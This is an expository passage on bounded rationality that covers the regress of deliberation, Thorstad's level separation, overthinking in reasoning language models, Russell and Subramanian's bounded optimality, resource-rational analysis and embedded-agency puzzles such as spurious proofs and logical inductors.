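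Economists face a version of the regress when they explain people's imperfect choices by saying that better ones would take too much effort. Models that do this often assume that people pick the best decision procedure, allowing for the effort it takes. Lipman asks why someone who can't find the best action should be able to find the best procedure. He tries to answer this by constructing a complete description of the agent's options. He starts with a set of actions and adds every procedure for reducing the agent's uncertainty about them. Then he adds the agent's uncertainty about those procedures, the procedures for reducing that uncertainty, and so on. He is looking for a fixed point, a set of options that already contains every way of thinking about the options in it.

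Going through all the finite levels is not generally enough to reach a fixed point. For example, a procedure might first calculate something about the actions, then something about ways of thinking about them, and go up another level at each step. This procedure uses every level, so it belongs to no single level and becomes an option only after Lipman combines them all. The agent may be uncertain about this new procedure too, so the construction has to continue. Lipman proves that it reaches a fixed point if it continues far enough into the transfinite numbers, which extend counting beyond all the finite numbers.

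His proof limits how much a single calculation can reveal. Without some limit, there could always be more procedures than the agent's uncertainty could account for. The ordinary infinite sequence is long enough if the number of steps has a finite limit and each calculation has finitely many possible results and depends on finitely many aspects of the agent's uncertainty. A computer with a deadline seems to meet these conditions.

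Lipman builds this hierarchy for the economist who wants to predict what the agent will do, and the agent itself doesn't have to work through it. Once the description is complete, he argues, we have to assume that the agent takes whichever option it perceives as best. We can therefore consistently describe a limited agent as using the "optimal" procedure. But Lipman allows that the agent's perceptions may be completely wrong, so an optimal procedure in his sense can still be a bad one. His result answers a logical objection to economists' models, but an agent can't use it to decide when to stop thinking.

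An agent might be able to stop if it knew that more thinking about how to think would make no difference. Thorstad describes theorems that identify a level above which deliberation always leads to the same basic action. The economists Mongin and Walliser studied the regress before Lipman did, in *Infinite Regressions in the Optimizing Theory of Decision* (1988), and Lipman says that their approach and conclusions are quite different from his. In 2000 Philippe Mongin found that a solution to the regress exists only if the agent's procedure leads to the same action in every state of the world. This restriction is severe because a courier whose procedure always led to the bridge, whether or not the radio reported a jam, would be ignoring useful evidence.

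In 1983, Jon Elster made the simpler proposal that, at some level, the agent should decide to stop deliberating and take an option that is good enough. Thorstad objects that acting without deliberation doesn't guarantee a satisfactory result. Someone looking for a good enough option must also decide what counts as good enough, where to look first and when to change the threshold, and could deliberate about each. Elster is right that every agent stops somewhere, but he still needs a reason for thinking that the stopping point is rational. A courier who always leaves at nine o'clock, for example, has stopped planning without working out whether nine is the best time to leave.

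### The hotel six miles away

Thorstad connects the regress with another puzzle, which he calls the problem of rational irrationality. Suppose you need a hotel room for a conference. You look at rooms one at a time and book the first that costs less than $150, is within five miles, has at least three stars and offers continental breakfast.

This is often a sensible way to choose. A full comparison may take more effort than it is worth, or be beyond your abilities. Simple rules sometimes even give better results than complicated ones, which can fit accidents in past data instead of real patterns. But under your rule, a $149 room is as good as a $1 room, a low price can't make up for a missing breakfast, and anything not on your list, such as a rewards programme, doesn't count. So your method can seem rational and still lead to a booking that doesn't. For example, you might reject an excellent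 $100 room with a great rewards programme because it is six miles away, and then book a barely satisfactory room for almost $150.

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight accepted that it is rational to be irrational when deliberation takes more time and effort than it is worth. Thorstad finds this uncomfortably close to a paradox and considers two common ways of avoiding it before offering his own.

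Some theorists judge an action by the deliberation that led to it, an approach that has been called the way of indirection. Herbert Simon, who introduced the term "bounded rationality", wrote that behaviour is procedurally rational "when it is the outcome of appropriate deliberation". If your checklist was an appropriate way to choose a room, then booking that room was rational too. Some theorists apply the same test to deliberation, which is then rational if it results from a rational choice of how to deliberate. That choice must be judged in turn, which starts a regress. They can stop it at a fixed point like Lipman's by deriving every lower-level judgement of rationality from the best option there.

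Thorstad's main objection is that this forces us to give the same verdict on the action, the deliberation and the choice of how to deliberate. He uses a puzzle in which a bat and a ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many intelligent people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. They seem to replace "$1 more than the ball" with "$1", which makes the sum easy.

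Their reasoning has gone wrong, but they may be supervising it quite well. In experiments, people take longer and feel less confident on this question than on similar questions without the trap, so they appear to notice the risk of error. They could avoid all such mistakes only by checking every quick answer, which would waste a lot of effort, so a rational policy for checking lets some mistakes through. Thorstad wants to say that the answer and the reasoning were irrational even though the supervision was rational. Anyone who thinks the rationality of the answer and the reasoning depends on the rationality of the supervision can't say this.

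The way of weakening lowers the standard, so that an action only has to be good enough. The philosopher Michael Slote has defended a moral theory of this kind. Under the lower standard, the disappointing hotel room could be a rational choice, but Thorstad thinks people would also be permitted to turn down free gains. For example, a home-seller could settle for a satisfactory price even if asking for more would bring no delay or risk. Thorstad also points out that people who discover they have booked the wrong room usually want to change it rather than insist that it was good enough.

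Thorstad adds a more serious case. A mother is so busy finding money for food and electricity that she gives little thought to a loan. She borrows more than she can repay, and her family is evicted. Thorstad thinks she divided her attention rationally but that her family can still blame her for taking the loan. He concludes that taking it was irrational.

His own solution, level separation, judges the action and the deliberation separately, each by a maximising standard. Booking a room is rational only if no other room has a higher expected utility, and the same test applies to ways of searching for a room. The two verdicts can differ because the effort of searching counts against the search method but not against the room.

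Suppose the best room is worth 10 to you. A full comparison would find it but takes time worth 5, while a checklist takes time worth 1 and finds a room worth 7 on average. The full comparison yields 10 – 5 = 5 and the checklist yields 7 – 1 = 6 on average, so you should use the checklist. If you then book a room worth 7 when one worth 10 was available, on this account your search was rational but your booking was not. Since a rational search doesn't make the booking rational, we no longer have to say that it was rational to act irrationally.

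Thorstad also wants theorists to pay at least as much attention to the process as to the result. He imagines someone who thinks society should house people unless they lost their homes through their own irrational choices. This person would deny the mother help if they judged her by the loan, but would help her if they judged her by how she divided her attention.

He also uses level separation to answer the regress. An agent may have to decide how to act, how to deliberate and how to choose a way of deliberating, but each problem can have its own rational solution, so we don't need one that solves them all at once. People probably face only the first few levels, because they can't respond to reasons at the higher ones. If someone did face a twelfth level, it might be rational to do nothing there. People also don't have to calculate the value of more thought, since a feeling that an answer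 is wrong may be enough to make them look again.

This explains how someone can rationally stop thinking without first proving that it is time to stop. It is less helpful to an engineer, who has to decide what should make a machine reconsider.

### A reply on Simon's behalf

A defender of Simon can answer the objection about the bat and ball by applying his definition to the answer but not to the deliberation behind it. Simon defined rational behaviour as the result of appropriate deliberation, and misreading "$1 more than the ball" is not appropriate deliberation, even if it resulted from a sensible policy. The answer of 10 cents is then irrational, as Thorstad wants. Thorstad could ask why the rationality of an action should depend on the deliberation behind it if the rationality of deliberation doesn't depend on the policy behind it. The defender might reply that people weigh the reasons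 for an action when they deliberate about it, whereas they don't weigh those reasons when they follow a general policy for checking answers.

The hotel example also gives the defender an argument. Someone who searches the way Thorstad recommends will predictably make bookings that he calls irrational, and could reliably avoid them only by searching in a way he also calls irrational. Thorstad accepts that rationality can't require methods beyond our abilities, so it seems odd for it to require results that we could reliably get only by using a method he considers irrational. He has a fair answer in this case, because the better room was on the screen and the guest could have booked it. His answer would be weaker if the guest had never reached that page of the search results.

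There is also an argument for judging the process first. Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, reports Abelard Podgorski's point that people need time to change their beliefs when they get new evidence. We can't say how much delay is reasonable without knowing how long it is rational to deliberate. Thorstad uses this to show that questions about the process are important, but he leaves open Simon's stronger view that beliefs inherit their rationality from it.

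Other critics think Thorstad's standard is too demanding. In Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* and the discussion after it, Z Quanbeck objects to the version in Thorstad's book *Inquiry Under Bounds*. If an inquiry is rational only when nothing else would do more good, Quanbeck argues, hardly anyone inquires rationally. For example, a person reading celebrity gossip could have been finding out how to help others. This is awkward for Thorstad because he wants to show that many apparent biases come from rational inquiry. Quanbeck would add less demanding standards, such as whether an inquiry serves the person's own goals.

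Thorstad replies that any maximising theory makes it hard to identify the best option, and that people can often find good options more easily. He suggests we could treat rationality as a matter of degree, so that a good choice might be fairly rational without being the best. This makes his view less harsh but also brings it closer to the view of those who want to weaken the standard. "Fairly rational" needs a baseline too, since the zero of a utility scale is arbitrary.

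This dispute makes little difference to someone choosing a hotel. Both sides recommend the checklist and can agree that another room would have been better. They disagree about whether the booking should be called irrational, which matters more when calling a choice irrational also blames the person who made it, as with the mother who took the loan.

### Language models that think too long

The computing time that reasoning language models use for thinking is easy to measure, because they write out intermediate steps before they answer and every token takes computing time. Some early models used far too many tokens on easy questions. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, found that reasoning models used about 20 times as many tokens as conventional models to answer the question in the title. One reasoning model worked out the sum in 13 different ways. The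 later solutions had almost no chance of changing the answer, so their value of computation was negative.

Extra thinking can also make an answer worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues gave models simple questions with distracting details and varied how long the models reasoned. One question mentioned an apple and an orange, gave a 61% probability that they were particular varieties, and asked how many fruits there were. The Claude models became more distracted the longer they reasoned. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which assumes the agent updates its probabilities correctly. A model that gives irrelevant details more weight each time it returns to them can get worse answers by thinking longer, even if the tokens are free.

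Models may also think less when a problem gets harder. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave models puzzles of adjustable difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, moving three discs takes at least seven moves, and moving ten takes at least 1,023. The models used more tokens as the puzzles became harder, until they neared the difficulty at which their accuracy collapsed. Then they began to use fewer, although they were well below their token limit. On easy puzzles, they often found the right solution early and then explored wrong ones.

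A model can be right to use fewer tokens on the hardest puzzles. If more thought has almost no chance of producing a solution, it should give up and save the computation. Critics pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles in the same experiment had no solution, so stopping early would be right for those. We can't tell from token counts alone whether a model correctly judged a puzzle to be hopeless or gave up too soon.

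Newer models have replaced those in all three experiments, so the results are a poor guide to how much current systems overthink. A more direct test would separately vary the reward for a correct answer and the penalty for each token. A model that estimated the value of computation well would think for longer when the reward rose and stop sooner when the penalty rose. For example, a 0.2 chance of improving its result from 10 to 13 is worth 0.6 on average, so the model would keep thinking if the total penalty for doing so were 0.5 and answer immediately if it were 0.7.

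## The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress of thinking about thinking by having a designer choose the agent's program before the agent starts. The program determines both how the agent thinks and what it does, so the agent's score already reflects any time it wastes thinking.

### From actions to programs

A computer that plays chess against grandmasters under tournament rules has limited time to choose its moves. A perfectly rational player would make the best move given its evidence as soon as a position appears, but no real computer can do this, because finding the move takes time. A calculatively rational player may lose on time before it finds the move, and a metalevel rational player would have to choose the best computations without spending any time on the choice. A bounded-optimal player runs the program that earns the most points on average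 on that computer.

Some program always meets this last standard. Russell and Subramanian imagine a computer with eight megabytes of memory, or 2²⁶ bits. It can hold at most 2 to the power of 2²⁶ different programs. That number has about 20 million digits, but it is finite, so at least one program scores as high as any other. However, there may be no program that can play chess in the best possible way on this computer.

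The formal definition starts with an agent function f, which is Russell and Subramanian's name for a policy. An architecture M is a fixed machine that runs a program one time step at a time. Agent(l, M) is the agent function that results from running program l on M, and its action may be to do nothing while the machine is still thinking. E is a set of environments with a probability for each, and V is the expected utility of what happens. A perfectly rational agent has the function

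f_opt = arg max_f V(f, E)

where f can be any agent function at all. A bounded-optimal agent has the program

l_opt = arg max_l V(Agent(l, M), E)

where l must be a program that M can run. Russell and Subramanian call an agent function "feasible" on M if one of those programs produces it. Fewer functions are feasible than computable, because a program that computes a function can take as long as it likes, while an agent has to act at the right moment. The perfectly rational function is usually not feasible.

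Limits on a machine can also change how agents treat each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If players without such limits know how many rounds they will play, the only equilibrium is to betray each other in every round. But Russell and Subramanian cite Abraham Neyman's theorem that an almost fully cooperative equilibrium exists if the players are simple enough machines.

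### Failing every hard problem

Suppose a designer can choose between two programs. A quick rule scores 9 on each easy problem and 0 on each hard one, while a slow planner scores 7 on each easy problem and 8 on each hard one. If 90 out of 100 problems are easy, the quick rule totals 810 and the planner 710. If only 50 are easy, the planner totals 750 and the quick rule 450. They tie at 720 when 80 are easy.

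When 90 problems are easy and ten are hard, the better program fails all ten hard ones, although the same machine could have scored 8 on each by running the planner. So the best program can take actions that are not the best, and someone who saw only those failures would wrongly conclude that the designer had made a mistake.

If the machine has enough memory, it could hold both methods and check each problem before choosing one. Suppose each check lowers the score by 1 point. The combined program then scores 8 on easy problems and 7 on hard ones, which gives it 780 points when 80 are easy. It is the best of the three programs when 51 to 87 of the problems are easy. With 90 easy problems it scores 790, which is less than the quick rule scores, so the designer should still use the quick rule alone.

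### Sorting letters

Russell and Subramanian work out the best program for a machine that reads the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. The machine has several recognition procedures, each with a known running time and average accuracy, and runs them in the order the designer chose. When the next letter is about to arrive, it uses the answer from the most accurate procedure that has finished.

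If the designer knows when the next letter will arrive, the best program is the most accurate procedure that finishes in time. If there is no deadline but each second of running time carries a fixed penalty, the best program is the procedure with the highest accuracy minus its total penalty. A sequence of procedures is useful only when the arrival time is uncertain.

Suppose one procedure takes 1 second and has an accuracy of 0.5, another takes 4 seconds and has an accuracy of 0.9, and the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 10 seconds. If the machine scores 0 when neither procedure has finished by then, the quick one alone scores 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 on average, and the slow one alone scores 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. If the machine runs the quick one and then the slow one, it has the quick answer from second 1 to second 5 and the slow answer after that, so it scores 0.4 ×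 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65 on average.

Russell and Subramanian simulated a mail sorter that could choose from 40 neural networks with different running times. The best sequence of networks and the best single network both scored highest at around six letters a minute, where the sequence scored about 7% higher on the same hardware. That percentage depends on the fact that they scored a letter in the wrong bin as 0. More erratic arrival times hardly affected the sequence's performance.

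A designer with imperfect information about the procedures can still build a nearly optimal program. Suppose the machine learns its procedures from experience, each procedure's accuracy is within 0.02 of the best for its running time, and the designer's estimates of those accuracies are off by at most 0.01. The resulting program then scores at most 0.02 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.04 less than the best one. But the proofs compare only programs that run procedures one after another, and Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve among more varied programs.

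### Close enough with a faster machine

A small change to a machine can change which program is best for it. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser standard called asymptotic bounded optimality. A program l meets it if there is a constant k such that

V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n)

for every program l′ and every n above some fixed size. Here n measures how complex the environment is, V* is a program's lowest value in any environment of that complexity, and kM is the same machine running k times faster. In other words, the program needs only a fixed increase in speed to do at least as well as any rival.

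If the courier's route-finding program takes twice as many steps as it needs to, a computer twice as fast would make up for the extra steps. But a program that checks every possible order takes billions of times as many steps as dynamic programming for 20 stops, and the ratio keeps growing as the courier adds stops, so no fixed increase in speed can make up for it.

The looser standard is especially useful when a designer doesn't know how much time the agent will have. The agent can run the best program for a 1-second deadline, then the best ones for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on, keeping the best answer so far. Suppose it has to stop after 5 seconds. The programs for deadlines up to 8 seconds take at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds, or 3.75 seconds on a machine four times as fast. The faster machine will have an answer at least as good as the best 5-second program would have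 found on the original machine. A speed-up of four is enough for any deadline, because the programs' total running time on the original machine is always less than four times the time available.

For other programs, k might be much larger. A program that needed a machine a billion times faster would meet the definition but be useless in practice. Russell and Subramanian say they would be satisfied only if k were not enormous.

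### When improving each step makes things worse

An agent without limits can find the best policy by choosing the best action in each state, on the assumption that it will also choose well later. The Bellman equation expresses this as

V(s) = max_a [r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)]

V(s) is the value of being in state s, r is the immediate reward for action a, and the sum is the expected value of the next state.

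This method can fail for an agent with limits. Suppose a delivery robot has room for only one instruction, "turn left" or "turn right", which it follows at both junctions on its route. Turning left earns 10 at the church and 0 at the station, while turning right earns 4 at the church and 8 at the station. Always turning left earns 10 in total and always turning right earns 12, so the best program turns right at the church, even though turning left there would earn 6 more. The policy given by the Bellman equation, left at the church and right at the station, would earn 18, but the robot can't store it.

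King (2025), in *The Bellman equation does not apply to bounded rationality*, gives an example from cryptography. A program receives a scrambled string of 512 bits and has to guess how often the letter "e" appears in the hexadecimal original. Unscrambling the string would take far too long. The original has 128 digits, each with 16 possible values, so a sensible guess is 128/16 = 8. (King divides the number of bits by 16 and guesses 32.) King wrote the original of one particular string and knows that its answer is 10. A program could store that answer, but it would be using memory on a string it will almost certainly never receive, so the best program will probably guess 8 even for this string.

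King concludes that when an agent has limits, we can call its whole policy rational but not a single action. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, likewise says that no notion of rational action makes sense for a bounded system. In the robot example, we can still call turning left at the church the better action, so the example doesn't require such a strong conclusion. But a designer can't find the robot's best program by choosing the best action at each junction separately.

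Step-by-step reasoning can still work if each decision has its own penalty for thinking and the penalties add together. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) derives a Bellman equation of this kind for decision trees, for agents with limited computation. The robot's problem is different because its two decisions share one instruction. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, model limited memory by including how the agent forms memories. They don't assume that the agent forms its beliefs rationally, and what it remembers can depend on the resources that remembering takes.

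### The right values and mostly habits

An agent with exactly the right values would still have good reason to act mostly on learned habits. Suppose searching from scratch finds an action worth 10 but uses computation worth 3, while following a habit leads to an action worth 8 and uses computation worth 0.1. After subtracting the computation, the habit yields 7.9 and the search yields 7, so the habit is better even though the agent correctly values the other action more. If learning the habit took computation worth 450, the agent would recover that after 500 decisions.

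If the stakes were twice as high and the costs stayed the same, searching would win, 17 to 15.9. So a well-designed agent might follow habits in routine cases and search when a decision is important or the situation is too unfamiliar for its habits to be reliable. The program doesn't need to contain the values it serves. In Russell and Subramanian's framework, the utility function defines the designer's problem, and a mail sorter can run good procedures without representing why correct sorting matters.

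People seem to work in a similar way. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) suggests that evolution, childhood development and learning have already found good ways of making most of the decisions people face. Someone choosing breakfast can therefore use a simple rule without first working out whether it is the best one.

Habits make an agent's values harder to infer from its behaviour. An observer who sees the agent repeatedly take the action worth 8 might conclude that it prefers that action. Habits can also stop working when circumstances change, as the quick rule would if half the problems became hard.

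Faster hardware makes searching more worthwhile. If the penalty for a search fell from 3 to 0.5, the agent in the first example would do better to search every time. A superintelligence might therefore search in many cases where people rely on habit. But if each extra step in a plan doubles the length of the search, even a very fast machine would have to reuse a lot of what it had already learned.

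### When every agent counts as optimal

If we define the limits tightly enough, every agent is optimal. A machine that can run only one program is running the best program available to it, even if that program makes a courier drive in circles. We could also make a bad program optimal by choosing a suitable mix of problems or scale of value. *Dynamic programming and behavioral rules* uses a modified Bellman equation that allows for approximate optimisation to prove that any rule of behaviour is a solution to infinitely many decision problems. Saying that someone's behaviour solves some problem is therefore uninformative.

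Engineers can usually avoid this objection because they know the machine's speed and memory before they write the program. It is more serious when researchers apply the standard to people, whose mental limits are uncertain. Russell remarks that with enough assumptions, we can show that apparent human mistakes come from a program well designed for human hardware.

Resource-rational analysis, the method that Lieder and Griffiths propose, is an attempt to do this in a disciplined way. The researcher describes a problem that the mind has to solve and the mental operations available to solve it, with their costs. The researcher then derives the best strategy:

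h* = arg max_h {E[u(result)] – E[cost of using h]}

Here h is any strategy a human brain can carry out, and its cost includes the time and mental resources the person could have used for something else. If people don't behave as the model predicts, the researcher revises the assumptions and tests the model again. A researcher who keeps adding limits until the observed behaviour looks optimal has learned very little, and Lieder and Griffiths admit that such models can be hard to falsify in practice.

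Bates, Sims and Jacobs (2020), in *The importance of constraints on constraints*, complain that researchers can assume a different limit for each kind of task. In models of decision-making people save time, in models of memory they save storage, and in models of language they save effort in communicating. Bates, Sims and Jacobs would use the same limit for every task, on how much information a mental process can carry. Lieder and Griffiths reply that a shortage of time is different from a shortage of memory, and that researchers have to support each assumed limit with evidence or test it.

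Assuming that people are optimal may help researchers build a model and identify people's limits, but it can't show that people are optimal. If a psychologist works out someone's memory capacity by assuming that they use it perfectly, a good fit is no evidence that they do. It would be more convincing to find in a separate test that the person can hold four items in memory, and then use that to predict how they will perform on a new task. Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, also insists on separating the researcher's method from the claim that people are resource-rational. Colombo (2020), in *Resource-rationality as a normative standard of human rationality*, accepts the method but doesn't think it establishes how people ought to reason.

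If researchers specify the problem in advance, they can find that people fall short of the standard. Lieder and Griffiths describe experiments in which people judge, for example, whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right, and try to earn points as quickly as possible. Waiting for more evidence improves each answer but leaves less time for other questions. People wait longer than they would under the strategy that earns points fastest. Someone could still argue that they are acting optimally by assuming that they hate making mistakes, but that assumption would need separate evidence.

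### Choosing the program and changing the machine

A best chess program exists for Russell and Subramanian's eight-megabyte computer, but they don't identify it, and nobody could test all 2 to the power of 2²⁶ candidates one by one. The designer compares programs on the agent's behalf, but may be no more able to finish the comparison than the agent is. The designer also needs to know which environments are likely, because a program that is best for the wrong mix of problems may do badly, as AIXI does with a bad prior.

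Lieder and Griffiths attribute the comparison of people's strategies to evolution and learning. This explains how someone could have a good strategy without calculating that it is good, but it doesn't guarantee that the strategy is the best. They accept that what can easily evolve depends on what has already evolved, and they don't expect people's strategies to be perfect.

The definition also assumes a fixed machine, which makes it awkward for a superintelligence that can rebuild its own hardware. Suppose a machine earns 10 a day but could shut down for five days to install faster processors and then earn 20 a day. Over 8 days, it would earn 80 without the upgrade and 60 with it. Over 20 days, it would earn 200 without and 300 with. Judging the machine only by its earnings during the shutdown would miss the reason for upgrading.

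We can keep the standard by defining the machine as it was at the start and treating an upgrade as one of its actions. The best program for the original machine then includes a decision about whether to upgrade, which depends on how long the machine will run. After an upgrade, the machine may be able to run a better program than the one it started with, so which program is best depends on whether we judge by the original machine or the upgraded one. We also need to ask how a program should rewrite itself.

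Asymptotic bounded optimality might make the exact hardware less important. Russell and Subramanian speculate that designs that are good by this looser standard would remain good over fairly wide changes in speed. They exclude machines so small that a slight change would alter the best design, and machines so powerful that they could compute the best decisions. For people, Lieder and Griffiths more modestly treat the limits as fixed within a given analysis. They suggest redoing the analysis if the limits change enough, as they can when a child's brain develops or an adult becomes exhausted.

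### Breadth and depth in moral decisions

*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) applies similar ideas to ethics. It argues that an agent with limited resources has to trade the breadth of its moral reasoning against its depth. Breadth is the number of people or groups the agent considers separately, plus the number of links between them. An agent that lumps several people together has to treat them all alike. Depth is how many steps ahead the agent follows the consequences.

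Suppose a council is deciding whether to build a dam that will affect four villages. If it considers every village and the link between each pair, its analysis has a breadth of 4 + 6 = 10. If the council can do 60 units of reasoning, and an analysis takes breadth times depth in years, it can look six years ahead. If it groups the villages into upstream and downstream, the breadth is only 2 + 1 = 3, and it can look 20 years ahead. The council may learn from the detailed analysis that one village will flood next year, and from the longer one that silt will block the river in 15 years.

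Kanwal and colleagues define the ideal decision as the one that maximises the sum of present and future welfare, with each later step counting for less. If each year counts for 90% as much as the one before, the years after the sixth have 0.9⁷, or about 48%, of the total weight, and the years after the twentieth have about 11%. This favours the longer analysis if the villages within each group have similar needs, but may not if their needs are very different.

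Two councils with the same values could therefore disagree because they divided their attention differently. Kanwal and colleagues define "moral regret" as the expected loss compared with an unlimited reasoner. On their account, people can make moral progress by reducing this loss with the resources they have, or by gaining resources through better institutions or technology. They also argue that AI systems should expand their moral reasoning as their capacity grows, because copying human judgements could reproduce human limits. That would help only if the systems had good values to reason from, which Kanwal and colleagues do not try to specify.

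Kanwal and colleagues go further and treat ethical theories as efficient strategies for different situations. A rule such as "never flood an inhabited village" would save the council a lot of calculation. But many people who accept the rule would deny that it is a shortcut to maximising welfare, and would keep it even if the calculation took no effort. The proposal is presented as neutral between moral theories, but its ideal ranks actions only by the welfare they produce, which is close to consequentialism.

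The proposal also needs an independent way to measure an agent's resources, for the same reason resource-rational analysis does. Without one, a council that ignored the downstream villages could always say it had no attention to spare for them.

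## Agents that have to reason about themselves

An engineer choosing a program for a machine can imagine running each candidate and compare the results, because the engineer is not one of the candidates. An agent choosing its own next action can't compare its options from the outside, because the agent and its choice are both part of the world it is trying to predict.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the difference with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which is a function that turns button presses into pictures on a screen. He sits outside the game and can hold all of it in his head, so he can compare every sequence of presses and choose the one with the highest score. Emmy lives inside the world she wants to change, and is smaller than it and made of the same materials. She has no such function to maximise from outside. She will take only one action,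 and which one she takes is a fact about the world. If she knew herself well enough to work out that fact, she would know that she was not going to take any of her other options.

The usual way of comparing actions then breaks down. Expected utility depends on the probability of each outcome given the act:

P(outcome | act) = P(outcome and act) / P(act)

If Emmy is certain that she won't take an act, both numbers on the right are zero, and 0/0 is undefined. AIXI avoids this problem because, like Alexei, it is separate from its environment.

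### Five dollars or ten

Suppose a program can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It knows its own source code, and it knows that its tiny universe pays whichever amount it takes. It follows three instructions:

1. Spend a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if I take 5, I get x, and if I take 10, I get y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If you find a proof in which x is greater than y, take the 5.
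3. Otherwise, take the 10.

If the program searches for long enough, it always takes the 5, even though we would expect it to find no such proof and take the 10.

Let P be the statement "if the program takes 5, it gets 5, and if it takes 10, it gets 0". The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose P has a proof that the program has time to find.
2. The program finds it, sees that 5 is more than 0, and takes the 5.
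3. The universe pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The program doesn't take the 10. In standard logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. So if P has a proof, P is true.
6. The program can follow this reasoning too, so it can prove "if P has a proof, P is true".
7. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself.
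8. So P has a proof, and the program finds it and takes the 5.

The program has proved a true statement, "If it takes 10, it gets 0", but the statement is true only because the program doesn't take the 10. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious. More thinking doesn't help, and a program with too little time to find the proof would have gotten $10.

The instructions are slightly biased towards the 5, because the program takes the 5 if it finds a proof and takes the 10 only by default. A fairer program could search for any proof about what both bills pay, starting with the shortest, and take whichever bill pays more according to the first one it finds. It would take the 10 here, because the correct proof is very short. But spurious proofs can be short too, so the program might find one first if the payoffs were the same but the universe were harder to analyse.

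People don't seem to have this trouble. Someone who knows they will take the $10 may make the odd prediction that they would have to be blind to take the $5, but they still see that the $5 is worse. Demski and Garrabrant think the puzzle exposes a gap in the theory, which doesn't explain what it means to consider an action that you are not going to take. This concerns them more than the possibility that future machines will take the smaller sum.

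### Uncertainty, exploration and commitment

One repair is to make the agent less sure of what it will do, for instance by having it allow for hardware failure, so that no action has a probability of exactly zero. This avoids dividing zero by zero but doesn't make the agent's expectations sensible. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It will expect going right to turn out badly because it would be broken at the time, and it may keep going left for that reason without having learned anything about the path on the right.

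A better repair is epsilon-exploration, in which the agent occasionally takes an action it considers worse. A program that faced the two bills repeatedly and explored 1% of the time would soon discover what the $10 bill pays. It would then average 0.99 × $10 + 0.01 × $5 = $9.95, so exploring would cost five cents a round. The agent must not be able to predict when it is about to explore, because it might then treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing about its normal choices.

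Exploration can still teach the wrong lesson, because it shows what happens when the agent acts unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying to be a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. A random theft might pay well because the interviewer couldn't have foreseen it, but an agent that routinely stole would never get the job.

The best action can also depend on what someone else infers from the agent's habits. In another of their examples, Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. She loses less on average if she never shows her card than if she always shows low ones. If she never shows it, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents each game. If she always shows low cards, she loses nothing when she draws one, but Bob knows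 that a hidden card is high, so she loses $1 whenever she draws a high card, an average of 50 cents a game.

Under a proposal called updateless decision theory, Alice would hide even a low card, because she would have committed to doing so before she drew it. This works when the agent's earlier self could foresee every situation, but an agent smaller than its world will sometimes think of possibilities its earlier self never considered.

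### Knowing the evidence but not what follows

Emmy might know the laws of physics and the exact state of her universe and still be unable to work out what happens next. As Savage pointed out, the standard theory leaves no room for this kind of ignorance. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does, so the laws of probability require an agent to be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. For someone who hasn't calculated the digit, 10% would be a more sensible probability.

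Garrabrant and colleagues treat an agent's probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so an agent that gives a statement a probability of 10% will buy or sell shares in it for 10 cents. A slow but reliable process keeps proving more statements. The agent is a "logical inductor" if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited loss.

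Suppose the agent kept paying 30 cents for a share that is worth $1 if some distant digit of π is a 7. A trader could sell it one share for each new digit and gain 20 cents a share on average, or about $2,000 after 10,000 digits. To avoid unlimited losses, the agent has to lower its price towards 10 cents, assuming nobody has a quick way to predict the digits.

Some computable program meets this standard, and Garrabrant and colleagues derive many guarantees from the standard. The agent's probabilities converge and become consistent with one another in the limit. The agent also learns to recognise patterns long before it could prove each case. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

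Logical inductors can also hold accurate beliefs about their own beliefs. Suppose you have to judge the claim "At 10 o'clock tomorrow, you will give this claim a probability below 80%." Being confident at that time that the claim is true would make it false, and being confident that it is false would make it true. A logical inductor facing a series of such claims learns to give them probabilities ever closer to 80%, so that it can't tell whether each probability will be above or below 80%. It also learns to trust its later opinions, roughly in the sense that learning it will be confident in a claim later makes it more confident now.

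These guarantees hold only in the limit, or with poor bounds on how long they take to apply. Garrabrant and colleagues also say that their algorithm uses resources inefficiently and doesn't choose what to think about. They don't know whether it has good beliefs about what would follow if something provably false were true. An agent that can prove it will take the $5 needs such a belief about what would happen if it took the $10, so being good at mathematics isn't enough to escape the trap.

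### Rational without a known best

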